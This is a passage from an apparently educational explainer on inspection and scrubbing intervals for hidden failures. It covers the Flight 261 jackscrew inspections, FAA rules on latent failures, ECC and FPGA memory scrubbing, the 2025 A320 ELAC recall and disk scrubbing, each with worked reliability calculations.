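With a fixed delay D, the best interval no longer follows a square-root rule. Suppose each check costs c and a failure costs K more than a timely repair. Up to T = D, failures never happen and checks cost c/T an hour, so longer intervals are cheaper. Beyond D, the hourly cost is c/T + λK(1 − D/T), which rises with T whenever λKD is greater than c. In that case the best interval is D. The cost starts rising abruptly once T passes D, whereas in the basic model it is nearly flat around the minimum. Real delays vary and nobody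 knows them exactly, so a sensible planner chooses an interval well short of D.

### Several imperfect looks at a growing defect

Real checks also miss some defects. Suppose each check finds a detectable defect with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and checks come every D/3. Three checks then fall within the detectable period, and the probability that all three miss the defect is 0.3³ = 0.027. With only one check per period, the probability of a miss is 0.3, so tripling the number of checks cuts failures by a factor of about 11. In the valve model, tripling the number of tests only cuts the time in a faulty state to a third.

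Flight 261 fits this calculation well because its detectable period began almost exactly at a check. The nut was at the replacement limit in September 1997 and failed nearly 9,000 hours later. The table shows how many later checks would have fallen within those 9,000 hours, and the probability that all of them would have missed the wear. The figure of 0.7 is an assumption, and the chance of detection would probably have risen as the wear grew.

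| Check interval (flight hours) | Looks before the failure | Chance that all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 9,550 (Alaska Airlines in 2000) | 0 | 100% |
| 7,200 (manufacturer's recommendation in 1996) | 1 | 30% |
| 5,000 (Alaska Airlines in 1985) | 1 | 30% |
| 3,600 (manufacturer's first recommendation) | 2 | 9% |
| 2,000 (FAA order after the crash) | 4 | 0.8% |

The NTSB describes a standard practice of allowing at least two inspections between when a crack in an airframe becomes visible and when it causes a failure. That requires an interval of D/2 or less, but D depends on how fast the part wears. At the expected 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours, a nut takes about 60,000 hours to go from the replacement limit to the point where its threads give way. On a Hawaiian Airlines DC-9, where abrasive grit had got into the grease, a nut wore 15 times as fast, which shortens D to 4,000 hours. Two checks at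 the new 2,000-hour interval would barely fit, with the second coming just as the threads began to fail.

The NTSB therefore thought that 2,000 hours might still be too long. The FAA replied that a nut with 0.080 inches of play could still carry the required loads, and that mechanics now had to look for metal shavings at each greasing, which was due every 650 hours. Shavings are a separate sign of fast wear. The NTSB was not satisfied, because nobody knew the highest possible wear rate and mechanics sometimes skip a task or do it badly.

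The end-play check was unreliable. After the crash, the NTSB collected 3,174 readings from 1,493 aircraft. Successive readings on the same aircraft should have been almost identical, but the correlation was only 0.55 between the first and second readings and 0.42 between the second and third. The correlations may be low partly because the nuts differed little from each other, so that even small errors had a large effect. But some errors were large. On another badly worn Alaska Airlines aircraft, the check gave about 0.052 inches at one tool setting and 0.082 at a slightly lower one, while a bench measurement gave 0.048.

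End-play checks can also overstate wear. A workshop measured 154 assemblies that airlines had removed in 2000. Airlines had removed 49 of them because of high end-play readings, but only 12 of the 154 exceeded the limit, though some airlines may have used a stricter limit. Checking more often with an inaccurate gauge leads to more unnecessary replacements. *A delay time model with imperfect and failure-inducing inspections* (Flage, 2014) adds such false alarms to the model, along with inspections that cause failures.

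Repeated checks help much less when they share a cause of error. Suppose a badly made tool hides the same 10% of defects at every check, and ordinary mistakes bring the total chance of a miss to 30%, as before. The chance that three checks all miss a defect is then about 11% instead of 2.7%. Alaska Airlines had made its own tool for the end-play check, and in tests similar tools sometimes gave readings up to 0.005 inches too low. The NTSB could not determine whether this affected the 1997 check. But the five identical readings of 0.033 inches came from one crew using one tool in one session, so their agreement showed that the result was repeatable without confirming that it was correct.

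### Hidden failures in maintenance planning and certification

Airlines and manufacturers plan maintenance with a method called MSG-3, after the Maintenance Steering Group that developed it. For each function, planners ask whether the crew would notice its loss during normal duties. If not, the failure is hidden. Planners then consider tasks that prevent the failure or catch it early, such as greasing or measuring wear, and **failure-finding tasks**, which check whether a backup still works. A failure-finding task is the aviation equivalent of a proof test.

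An airline can change many of these intervals fairly easily. Alaska Airlines could extend a periodic check by up to 10% without FAA approval, as long as it had supporting data available. However, some tasks, called **certification maintenance requirements**, come from the safety analysis of the design, and the aircraft's certification depends on them. An airline cannot extend the intervals for these tasks without permission from the FAA office responsible for certification.

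The FAA's 1994 guidance limited these requirements to tasks that show whether a failure has occurred, and excluded preventive maintenance. Measuring the wear on a working nut does not fit that definition well. An FAA engineer also testified that the safety analysis for aircraft systems did not apply to the nut because the agency treated it as part of the structure. The engineer further testified that nobody had the data to calculate a failure rate for wear.

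In 2002 the NTSB asked the FAA to address wear in certification. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for newly certified large aircraft, is partly a response to that request. It makes the certification maintenance requirements a mandatory part of the aircraft's maintenance instructions, and the FAA now says that these tasks can be used to detect wear as well as hidden failures.

The rule also limits latent failures directly. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and each catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show that:

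- adding further fault tolerance is impractical;
- once one latent failure is present, the average probability of the catastrophe is "remote", by convention at most 10⁻⁵ per flight hour;
- the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with any one active failure add up to no more than 1/1000.

The last limit prevents designers from neglecting a backup because the main part is very reliable. If the main part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour, the backup could be dead 10% of the time and the combined probability would still be 10⁻⁹. On one flight in ten, however, failure of the main part alone would cause disaster. Suppose the backup develops hidden faults at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ an hour, and T is the time between one moment when it is known to work and the next. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the guidance that accompanies the rule, calls T the exposure time. The 10⁻⁹ target alone would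 permit a check interval of more than 200,000 hours, longer than an airliner's working life. Keeping λT below 1/1000 requires a check every 1,000 hours.

The FAA originally proposed to apply the 1/1000 limit to every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would cover even a failure that was dangerous only in combination with three or four others. The Canadian and Brazilian authorities and Bombardier wanted the American text to match the European one, which had no such general limit. The FAA dropped the general limit, and the rule now requires manufacturers only to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise to keep the hidden period as short as possible. This requirement does not apply if the system would meet the main safety targets with the latent failure already present.

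The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had adopted its version in January 2020, in Amendment 24 to its standard CS-25. That version has the same 1/1000 limit for pairs of failures, but not the American exemption for systems that are safe enough with the latent failure present. Boeing, Garmin and others also wanted to restrict mandatory maintenance tasks to catastrophic and hazardous conditions, the two most serious categories. The FAA refused because a latent failure can also contribute to less serious conditions.

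These limits work best for parts with a known failure rate. A calculated probability of 1/1000 would be unreliable for a nut whose wear rate can rise 15-fold when grit gets into the grease.

### How little a run of clean checks shows

A few clean checks are weak evidence that an airline can check less often. If a share s of aircraft has a defect that the check would reveal, the chance that n aircraft all pass is (1 − s)ⁿ. Alaska Airlines' sample had five aircraft, and the chance that five all pass is still 5% when s is 45%. So even if all five had passed an end-play check, the airline could not have ruled out, at the usual 95% confidence, a defect in nearly half the fleet.

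It takes 299 clean checks to show that fewer than 1% of aircraft have the defect, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1% do. A fleet of 40 aircraft, each checked every 26 months, would need more than 160 years to complete 3,000 checks. If the check finds only 70% of defects, the 3,000 rises to about 4,300. The same reasoning gives the rule of thumb that after N hours without a fault, the fault rate could still be as high as 3/N.

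A lack of failures at the old interval is no evidence that the new one is safe, because the old checks may have been catching defects before they caused failures. Suppose every defect takes 7,000 hours to cause a failure. With perfect checks every 6,400 hours, no part fails in service, however many defects arise. With checks every 9,550 hours, 27% of the defects become failures. The NTSB similarly concluded that a lack of maintenance history should not generally justify longer intervals for critical tasks.

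Other airlines' experience can mislead too. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) compared airlines' inspection results after the crash. US Airways and Alaska Airlines both greased their jackscrews every 2,500 hours, but US Airways had no reportable problems among 62 aircraft, while Alaska had six among 34. If both fleets had been equally at risk, the chance of all six falling in Alaska's fleet would have been about 0.15%. Something other than the interval must have differed, and the quality of the greasing is an obvious candidate. US Airways' good record would therefore have been poor evidence for extending Alaska's interval.

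Wear measurements are more informative than a record that the part passed each check. Two readings on the same nut give a wear rate, and an unusually high rate is a warning long before the part reaches its limit. The accident aircraft had end-play checks in 1993, 1995 and 1997, but until July 2000 airlines did not have to record readings within the limits. The NTSB asked the FAA to make airlines keep every reading and calculate the wear rate of each assembly. Calculating that rate also requires a more accurate gauge, because a normal nut loses only 0.002 inches in 2,000 hours and the NTSB found that the check could be wrong by as much as 0.030 inches.

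## Scrubbing computer memory

A nut wears a little with every flight, and an inspector can measure how close it is to failure, but a bit in a computer's memory can flip between 0 and 1 without warning. In error-correcting memory, one wrong bit usually does no harm because the hardware can identify and correct it. The danger is a second wrong bit in the same small block of data, so scrubbing corrects the first before a second appears.

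Many flips come from radiation. A fast particle can strike a memory cell and reverse its contents without damaging it, which is called a **single-event upset**. Cosmic rays produce showers of such particles in the atmosphere. *When solar radiation grounds our planes*, from Australia's nuclear research organisation ANSTO, reports hundreds of times as many of them at cruising altitude as at sea level. Other wrong bits, called **hard faults**, come from defects in the chip and return after every correction.

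### A code that corrects one wrong bit

Server memory commonly stores 64 bits of data with 8 check bits as a 72-bit word. The usual code, called SEC-DED (single-error correction, double-error detection), corrects any single wrong bit in the word and detects any two.

In a smaller version with seven bits, positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits and the other four hold data. The hardware sets each check bit so that its group of positions contains an even number of ones. Group 1 is positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, group 2 is positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and group 4 is positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If bit 5 flips, groups 1 and 4 become odd while group 2 stays even, and 1 + 4 = 5 is the position of the wrong bit. This works for every position because each belongs to a different combination of groups.

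Two flips would make the hardware identify the wrong bit. If bits 5 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 2 become odd, which points to bit 3, even though bit 3 is correct. One more check bit, covering the whole word, prevents this mistake. After one flip the total number of ones is odd, but after two it is even while some of the groups are odd. The hardware can then detect that two bits are wrong, but not identify which two. Three flips can look the same as one, in which case the hardware flips a fourth bit and reports the error as corrected.

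Error-correcting memory checks and corrects a word only when something reads it. Even then, some memory controllers correct only the copy they send to the processor and leave the wrong bit in memory. If no program reads a word, a wrong bit in it may remain for as long as the computer runs.

### One pass of the scrubber

A scrubber reads every word in turn, whether or not a program needs it. One pass goes like this:

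1. The scrubber waits until the processor is not using the memory, then reads the next word with its check bits.
2. It recalculates the checks and compares them with the stored ones. If they agree, it moves on.
3. If one bit is wrong, it flips that bit back, writes the word to the same address and adds one to a counter.
4. If two bits are wrong, it cannot repair the word and reports the address. The operating system can then stop using that area of memory, or reload the data if another copy exists.
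5. After the last address, it starts again at the first.

If the processor writes to a word after the scrubber has read it but before the scrubber writes it back, the scrubber replaces the new data with the old. *HW/SW Co-Design of a Reliable Deep Space System* (di Gruttola Giardino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a scrubber designed for spacecraft that avoids this by always giving the processor priority.

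### How double errors accumulate

Let λ now be the rate of flips per word. Suppose that flips are independent and that the scrubber visits each word exactly once every T. The word is correct just after a visit. The chance of two or more flips before the next visit is 1 − e^(−λT)(1 + λT), which is close to (λT)²/2 when λT is small. Dividing by the length of the interval gives the rate of double errors per word:

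λ²T/2.

The formula for a single latent fault leads to the same result. The word contains one wrong bit for λT/2 of the time, and during that time further flips arrive at the rate λ. The second flip plays the part that the emergency plays for a shutdown valve. (One second flip in 72 hits the same bit and undoes the first, which lowers the rate by 1.4%.)

If the visits come at random moments, still T apart on average, the average wait from a flip to the next visit rises from T/2 to T, because flips are more likely to fall in long gaps, which cover more of the time. The rate of double errors therefore doubles to λ²T. Memory that relies on ordinary program reads to trigger repairs is closer to this case, and often worse, since programs read some words constantly and others never.

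Saleh, Serrano and Patel (1990), in *Reliability of Scrubbing Recovery Techniques for Memory Systems*, analysed both patterns for SEC-DED memory and derived simple expressions for the mean time to failure. For a memory of M words, the rates above give a mean time of 2/(Mλ²T) with periodic scrubbing and 1/(Mλ²T) with random scrubbing. Without scrubbing, the first double error comes after (1/λ)√(π/(2M)) on average.

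### One gigabyte, on the ground and in orbit

One gibibyte (1 GiB, or 2³⁰ bytes) of data fills about 134 million 72-bit words. Take an illustrative rate of 10⁻¹³ flips per bit per day for a quiet place on the ground. Each word then has λ = 7.2 × 10⁻¹² flips a day, and daily scrubbing leaves

134 million × (7.2 × 10⁻¹²)² × 1/2 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵

double errors a day. The table compares this with a harsh orbit, at 10⁻⁶ flips per bit per day, and with a solar storm in November 2025. In that storm, aircraft memory could have suffered about 60 upsets an hour per gigabyte, according to SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian centre that monitors solar activity. The table treats the storm's rate as if it lasted all day.

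| Conditions | Flips per bit per day | Flips a day in 1 GiB | Double errors a day, daily scrubbing | Double errors a day, scrubbing every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet ground | 10⁻¹³ | 0.001 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Aircraft in the storm | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,700 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
| Harsh orbit | 10⁻⁶ | 9,700 | 0.35 | 0.0036 |

Without scrubbing, the first double error in the harsh orbit would occur after a day and a half. With daily passes, double errors would occur about every three days, and with a pass every 15 minutes, about every nine months. Reading 1 GiB in 15 minutes takes 1.2 megabytes a second, a tiny fraction of a modern memory's bandwidth.

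Servers on the ground scrub their memory for reasons that this model leaves out. The same calculation suggests that scrubbing is pointless there, because the first double error would take some 41,000 years even without it.

### The best interval

Suppose that a pass over the whole memory costs c and a double error costs K. The cost per unit of time is

C(T) = c/T + KMλ²T/2,

and the best interval is

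T* = (1/λ)√(2c/(KM)).

The best interval between scrubbing passes is inversely proportional to the rate of bit flips, because a double error takes two flips. Memory with four times as many flips therefore needs four times as many passes. For a valve or a generator, the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the fault rate, so a fourfold increase in faults only doubles the number of inspections needed.

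If a pass costs 1 and a double error costs 10,000, the best interval for the gigabyte is 24 minutes in the harsh orbit and 464 years on quiet ground. A larger memory does not need shorter intervals if the cost of a pass grows in proportion to the number of words, because c/M then stays the same.

The cost is also more sensitive to errors in estimating λ. Underestimating λ by a factor of four makes the interval four times too long and raises the cost by 113%, compared with 25% under the square-root rule. This matters in space, where the rate can jump when a solar storm begins. A scrubber that counts its corrections can measure the current rate and adjust its interval.

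### What the model leaves out

*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009), by Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, examined two and a half years of records from Google's servers. It found 25,000 to 70,000 correctable errors per billion hours per megabit of DRAM, the type of chip that computers use as main memory. That is around 10⁻⁹ errors per bit per day, some 10,000 times the illustrative rate above.

But these errors were concentrated in a few memory modules. Only about 8% of modules had any correctable error in a given year, and a module that had one was at least 13 times as likely as an error-free module to have an error later in the same month. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that most of the errors came from hard faults.

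With independent bit flips at 10⁻⁹ and daily scrubbing, about 0.05% of 4 GiB modules would have an uncorrectable error each year. At Google the share was 0.22%, although many of the modules were smaller than 4 GiB. The comparison depends on how often each server scrubbed its memory, but independent flips would not be the main cause of uncorrectable errors at any realistic interval.

A single stuck bit is enough to make the calculation wrong. The scrubber can correct the word, but the stuck bit immediately makes it wrong again, so any further flip in that word causes a double error, however often the memory is scrubbed. At ground level in quiet conditions, this happens at a rate of 7.2 × 10⁻¹² a day, about 2,000 times the combined rate for all the healthy words in the gigabyte.

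One event can also flip several bits. If a share f of all events hits two bits of the same word, these events cause double errors at a rate of fλ per word, and scrubbing cannot prevent them. They outnumber the double errors from separate flips once f is greater than λT/2. In the harsh orbit, this threshold is one event in 28,000 with daily scrubbing and one in 2.7 million with a pass every 15 minutes. The two shutdown valves had the same common-cause problem, and the remedy is again to separate things that can fail together. Chip designers place the bits of one word apart, so that a particle which flips several neighbouring cells leaves only one wrong bit in each word it affects.

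*A Study of DRAM Failures in the Field* (Sridharan and Liberty, 2012) followed the memory of a large computing cluster for 11 months and used a scrubber to tell permanent faults from transient ones. If an error came back after the scrubber had corrected it, the study counted the fault as permanent. Most faults were permanent, though by a smaller majority than earlier studies had reported, and some affected a whole row or column of a chip. SEC-DED offers little protection against faults of that size. A stronger code called chipkill, which can reconstruct all the data from one failed chip, cut the rate of node failures from uncorrected memory errors by a factor of 42.

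So for computers on the ground, the choice of code matters more than the scrub interval. Scrubbing is probably most useful there for finding hard faults in words that no program is reading. An operator who sees the same address in the error log every day can retire that part of the memory or replace the module before a second fault occurs. Errors on disks also cluster, and scrubbing serves a similar purpose there.

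### Do caches need scrubbing?

A processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, small, fast memories on the chip. Engineers have disagreed about whether to scrub them. AMD built cache scrubbers into its Opteron server processors in the 2000s. In *Cache Scrubbing in Microprocessors: Myth or Necessity?*, Mukherjee, Emer and colleagues (2004) calculated how often two separate particle strikes would hit the same protected word, and found that only very large caches, of hundreds of megabytes or more, needed scrubbing.

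For a 32 MiB cache with 1,000 flips per billion hours per megabit, the formula for unscrubbed memory gives about 1,000 years until the first double error, even if the processor never replaces any of the data. In practice, the processor replaces most of the data quickly, which removes old flips without a scrubber.

A large operator has less margin, because the mean time to the first double error falls with the square root of the number of words. Among 10,000 such caches, it would be about 10 years. Caches have also grown, and AMD's EPYC 9684X server processor, from 2023, has 1,152 megabytes of third-level cache, which is in the range where the 2004 analysis found a need for scrubbing. Whether a cache of that size needs scrubbing today depends on the flip rate of its cells and on how long data stay in it. The calculation covers only double errors from separate strikes, and scrubbing would not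 prevent a double error from a single particle.

### Current practice

In servers, the memory controller usually does the scrubbing, which is called **patrol scrubbing**. It scrubs the whole memory in the background, typically once every 24 hours.

The DDR5 memory standard, which the industry body JEDEC published in 2020, adds a second layer of error correction inside the chip. Each chip protects every 128 bits of data with 8 check bits. When the processor reads a word, the chip corrects the outgoing copy but leaves the stored bits unchanged. A separate function, **error check and scrub**, writes corrections back to the stored data and counts the errors it finds, normally covering the whole chip within a day. The code inside the chip can correct one wrong bit but cannot reliably detect two, so servers still need the check bits on the module.

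AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips mounted next to the processor. The HBM3 generation also corrects errors inside the chips. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a system with 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 accelerators. On average, an H100 had memory errors 3.2 times as often as an older A100, although its other critical hardware was more reliable. Cui and colleagues judged the H100's mechanisms for recovering from memory errors insufficient for its larger memory.

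Di Gruttola Giardino and colleagues propose scrubbing only the memory that a spacecraft's software uses. Their design divides the memory into slices and uses one bit per slice to mark whether the scrubber should read or skip it. To set these bits, engineers list the variables in the compiled program, then run it under a debugger to record what memory it reserves during startup. The method relies on the program reserving no more memory after startup, a common rule for safety-critical software.

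If a program uses a fifth of the memory, a scrubber reading at the same speed finishes a pass in about a fifth of the time. It then checks each useful word five times as often, so by the λ²T/2 law those words have one fifth as many double errors. Flips in the unused words are harmless. When the team built the design on a programmable chip, it needed about a third as much extra logic as a conventional scrubber and used the same power. Their simulated tests started from the 280 flips a day that the Cassini probe recorded on its way to Saturn, with the rate adjusted for modern, smaller memory cells. They note that a single event that upsets several cells can still overwhelm the code, even if the scrubber checks only the useful words.

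### When a flip changes the circuit

A **field-programmable gate array** (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can change after manufacture. Its configuration memory determines what each logic element computes and which elements are connected. Engineers can send a new circuit design to a spacecraft already in orbit, but a bit flip in the configuration memory also changes the circuit.

*Differentiating Scrub Rates between Space-Flight Applications and Accelerated Single Event Radiation Testing*, a NASA presentation (Berg, LaBel and colleagues, 2013), contrasts configuration memory with ordinary memory, where a flip in a data word has no effect until something reads the word. Every configuration bit in use acts on the circuit all the time, so a flip can cause wrong results before any scrubber reaches it. Many flips still do nothing, because a typical design leaves most of the chip unused.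 *Scrubbing Optimization via Availability Prediction (SOAP) for Reconfigurable Space Computing* (Martin and George) cites a manufacturer's estimate that about 10% of the configuration bits are critical.

Berg and colleagues therefore advise against scrubbing a design that has no other protection, since the scrubber adds circuitry, power use and risk without preventing the errors. They recommend combining it with **triple modular redundancy**, in which three copies of a circuit do the same work and voters pass on the majority result. If a flip corrupts one copy, the other two outvote it. The vote fails if a second flip hits another copy of the same section, meaning the part of the circuit between one set of voters and the next, so scrubbing has to repair the first flip before that happens.

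Their example has 4 flips a day, a tenth of them in bits that the design uses, and 5,000 sections. Each bit can affect about 10 sections. The chance that two flips in used bits defeat a vote is then about 2/3 × 10/5,000, or 1 in 750, where 2/3 is the chance that the second flip hits a different copy. With T in days, the λ²T/2 law gives

0.4² × T/2 × 1/750 ≈ 0.0001T

failures a day. Scrubbing every 2.6 days would keep failures down to one in ten years, which supports the presentation's conclusion that an interval of days can be short enough.

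The presentation's formula, however, gives about 5,000 days for this design, which cannot be right. With the same inputs and no scrubbing, the first failure would come after about 86 days on average. The formula sets the number of scrubs per day equal to a quantity measured in flips per day squared, so its answer changes if the user counts in hours instead of days.

These chips use two main types of scrubber. A **blind** scrubber repeatedly overwrites the configuration with a trusted copy without checking for errors. A **readback** scrubber reads and checks the configuration, and writes only when it finds an error. According to Berg and colleagues, a blind cycle takes milliseconds and a readback cycle takes seconds. A readback scrubber that relies on a SEC-DED code can also introduce a new error by "correcting" the wrong bit after three bits have flipped. This is a concern in the Virtex-5,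 a widely used FPGA, where Martin and George report that nearly 10% of upsets affect two or three bits.

Martin and George compared three strategies in a mathematical model of two FPGA families in two orbits. Blind scrubbing gave the highest availability, because it does not have to detect an error before repairing it. They found that scrubbing can keep such systems working more than 99.999% of the time. But blind scrubbing does not work for missions where each upset must be detected so that the system can be reset. For those missions, Martin and George recommend identifying the flipped bit and ignoring the upset if the design does not use that bit, which cuts the time lost to resets by roughly a factor of ten.

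The two sources seem to disagree about whether scrubbing helps an unprotected circuit because they count different things. Martin and George's basic model assumes that the system works again as soon as the scrubber has repaired the configuration. This assumption suits a circuit that processes a stream of images, where one spoiled frame hardly matters. Berg and colleagues point out that scrubbing does not correct errors in the circuit's working data. Repairing the configuration is therefore not enough for a controller that has already stored a wrong position or sent a wrong command.

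### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it pitched down without any command from the pilots. It lost about 100 feet of altitude, according to the NTSB's preliminary account as reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

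The movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to preliminary US information relayed in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau. It probably happened while control was switching between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. JetBlue's technicians concluded from the flight data that ELAC 2 was the cause and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

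Airbus (2025) explained on 28 November that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus said the problem affected only one type of ELAC running one software version, L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Before the next flight, airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, by loading the old software or exchanging the computers. Airbus estimated three hours of labour per aircraft.

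Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 aircraft potentially needed the fix. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes this as half of the world's A320-family fleet and reports that the update behind the grounding was meant to protect against loss of control in flight.

Investigators have not established that radiation caused the event. The NTSB's preliminary account does not mention radiation, but it cites Airbus's assessment that the ELAC's software design was a "possible contributing factor". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) uses the same phrase. The directive still bans L104 but now accepts later approved versions as well as L103+. SIDC considers a particle strike the most likely trigger. That is plausible, but direct proof may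 be hard to find because a flipped bit leaves no trace once the computer has overwritten it.

New software could make a computer more sensitive to radiation because protection against radiation errors depends partly on software. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), a software safety engineer, explains that error-correcting memory does not protect the processor's registers and caches, so designers also rely on redundant computers and software checks. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computer did not cross-check, and that the software had too little protection of its own. Daniels acknowledges that this is a guess, as Airbus has not published the details.

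Daniels worked on the Airbus A380's landing-gear software, which kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted. If a bit flip changed one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the other two. Other recommended techniques include clearing the caches periodically and rewriting the processor's settings often. All of these techniques amount to scrubbing at very short intervals.

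The interval has to be short because a wrong value in a flight-control computer can affect the aircraft immediately. A daily patrol scrub would leave it in place for 12 hours on average, and 22 people on the JetBlue aircraft were injured within five seconds. If the software checks or rewrites a value 20 times a second, a wrong one lasts at most 0.05 seconds. The A380 software also recorded the number of corrupted values in permanent memory. Daniels suspects that upsets are quite common at cruising altitude, and such counts from aircraft in service would show how common they are.

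## Scrubbing disks for unreadable sectors

A hard disk stores data in sectors of 512 or 4,096 bytes, each with its own error-correcting code. If a sector contains more wrong bits than the code can correct, the disk cannot return the data. This is called a **latent sector error** because it goes unnoticed until something reads the sector, which may take years if the sector holds an old backup. *Understanding Latent Sector Errors and How to Protect Against Them* (Schroeder, Damouras and Gill, 2010) lists scratches, smeared particles and writes made with the head too far from the surface among the causes.

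Most storage systems keep enough redundant data on other disks to repair an unreadable sector. Scrubbing finds these sectors while the other disks still work.

### When another disk fails

An eight-disk array with single parity (RAID 5) groups its sectors in eights, one from each disk. In each group, seven sectors hold data and the eighth holds parity bits, which make the number of ones at each position even. If one sector is unreadable, the array calculates its contents from the other seven. If a whole disk fails, the array must do this for every sector on it, which requires reading every sector of the seven surviving disks. If one of those sectors is unreadable, its group is missing two sectors, and the array loses both because single parity can recover only one.

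Suppose that 10% of disks develop unreadable sectors within two years, each in a single burst at a random time, and that a scrubber reads every disk once every two weeks. An affected disk then has an undetected error for about one week out of 104. The chance that a given disk has one at a random moment is 0.10/104, or about 0.00096, and the chance that at least one of seven disks does is

1 − (1 − 0.00096)⁷ ≈ 0.67%.

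About one rebuild in 150 would lose data. If nothing had read the disks for two years, the chance would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

The failure of a disk plays the same part here as the emergency did for a shutdown valve. If each of N disks fails at a rate μ and develops sector errors at a rate λ, the array loses data at a rate of about

N(N − 1)μλT/2.

With 2% of disks failing each year, the array in the example would lose data about once every 930 years, but an operator with 10,000 such arrays would have 11 losses a year. The best scrubbing interval follows the square-root rule, unlike the best interval for memory words. With these numbers, a two-week interval is cheapest if a loss costs about 24,000 times as much as one pass over the array.

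A common shortcut gives a much higher risk. It assumes a fixed error rate, such as one unreadable bit for every 10¹⁵ bits read. A rebuild from seven 4 TB disks reads 2.2 × 10¹⁴ bits, so it would fail 20% of the time. But at that error rate, about four in five 4 TB disks would have had an error after two years of fortnightly scrubbing. Mahdisoltani, Stefanovici and Schroeder (2017), in *Improving Storage System Reliability with Proactive Error Prediction*, examined records from the backup company Backblaze. In the four 4 TB models they studied, only 0.24% to 2.5% of disks had replaced a bad sector with a spare. Schroeder and colleagues also reject the fixed-rate model because real errors come in bursts.

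Double parity (RAID 6) can recover from one failed disk and one unreadable sector in the same group. Scrubbing still matters, because a second disk can fail before the first is rebuilt.

### What NetApp's disks showed

The first large field study, published in 2007, covered 1.53 million disks in NetApp storage systems over 32 months. Schroeder and colleagues report that in that study 3.45% of the disks developed latent sector errors, a typical scrubbing pass took two weeks, and scrubbing found more than 60% of the errors. Application reads would have found some of these errors later, but perhaps only during a rebuild.

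Schroeder and colleagues analysed about 47,000 of the affected disks in more detail. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of errors were fewer than ten sectors from another error. The first tenth of a disk's address range contained 20% to 50% of its errors. In the year after the first error, 55% to 85% of disks had all their errors within one two-week period. The chance of finding further errors fell to about 1% per two-week period after ten weeks, and below 0.1% after thirty.

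This pattern suggests that a single event, such as a scratch, caused most of the errors on a typical affected disk. But the timing is accurate only to about two weeks, because the system recorded when it detected each error, not when the error arose.

These disks date from 2004 to 2006, and manufacturers no longer sell them. The Backblaze data are newer but also cover old models. Across seven models of 2 to 4 TB, the share of disks with replaced sectors ranged from 0.24% to 25%. If the models had been in service equally long, their error rates would differ by a factor of about 100, and the square-root rule would give intervals that differ by a factor of about ten. An average across all disks is therefore a poor guide for any one model.

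### Wrong data that the disk can read

Some errors are harder to find because the disk returns wrong data without reporting a problem. Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, studied this silent data corruption in NetApp systems over 41 months. They found about 400,000 blocks whose contents did not match their checksums, on 3,855 of 1.53 million disks. The systems detected 8% of these blocks during a rebuild, when it might have been too late to repair them.

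A scrub that only checks whether each sector is readable cannot find blocks that are readable but contain wrong data. NetApp's data scrub therefore also recalculates each block's checksum and then checks the parity. This still misses some errors, such as a write that the disk reports as complete but never makes, because the old data remain in place and match their old checksum.

In a single-parity array, the scrub can make this kind of error permanent. When the checksums are valid but the parity does not match, NetApp's scrub recalculates the parity from the data. If the data are out of date and the parity is correct, this destroys the only information the array could have used to recover the missing write. Double parity avoids the problem because it lets the system identify which block is wrong.

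### In what order to read the disk

Schroeder and colleagues compared several scrubbing orders, all with the same basic interval:

- **Sequential scrubbing** reads the disk from beginning to end at a constant slow rate, then starts again.
- **Local scrubbing** does the same until it finds an error, then quickly reads the sectors that follow it (128 MB in the main test) before returning to the normal rate.
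- **Accelerated scrubbing** reads the whole remainder of the disk quickly after finding an error.
- **Staggered scrubbing** divides the disk into regions, for example of 128 MB, and each region into segments of 1 MB. It reads the first segment of every region, then the second segment of every region, and so on. When it finds an error, it reads the rest of that region immediately.

A fifth order combines staggering with a faster reading rate after an error.

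Staggering helps because once the scrubber finds the first error in a cluster, it can search nearby for the others. Changing the scrubbing order does not by itself shorten the average wait, which is half a pass in any fixed order.

Suppose a single event damages three segments scattered at random through one region, and a pass takes 14 days. A sequential scrubber reaches all three at nearly the same time, after seven days on average. A staggered scrubber reads them at different times, so it reaches the first after 14/4 = 3.5 days on average and then finds the other two immediately. Staggering doesn't help if only one segment is damaged. It helps little if the three segments are adjacent, because the scrubber reads neighbouring segments only 2.6 hours apart.

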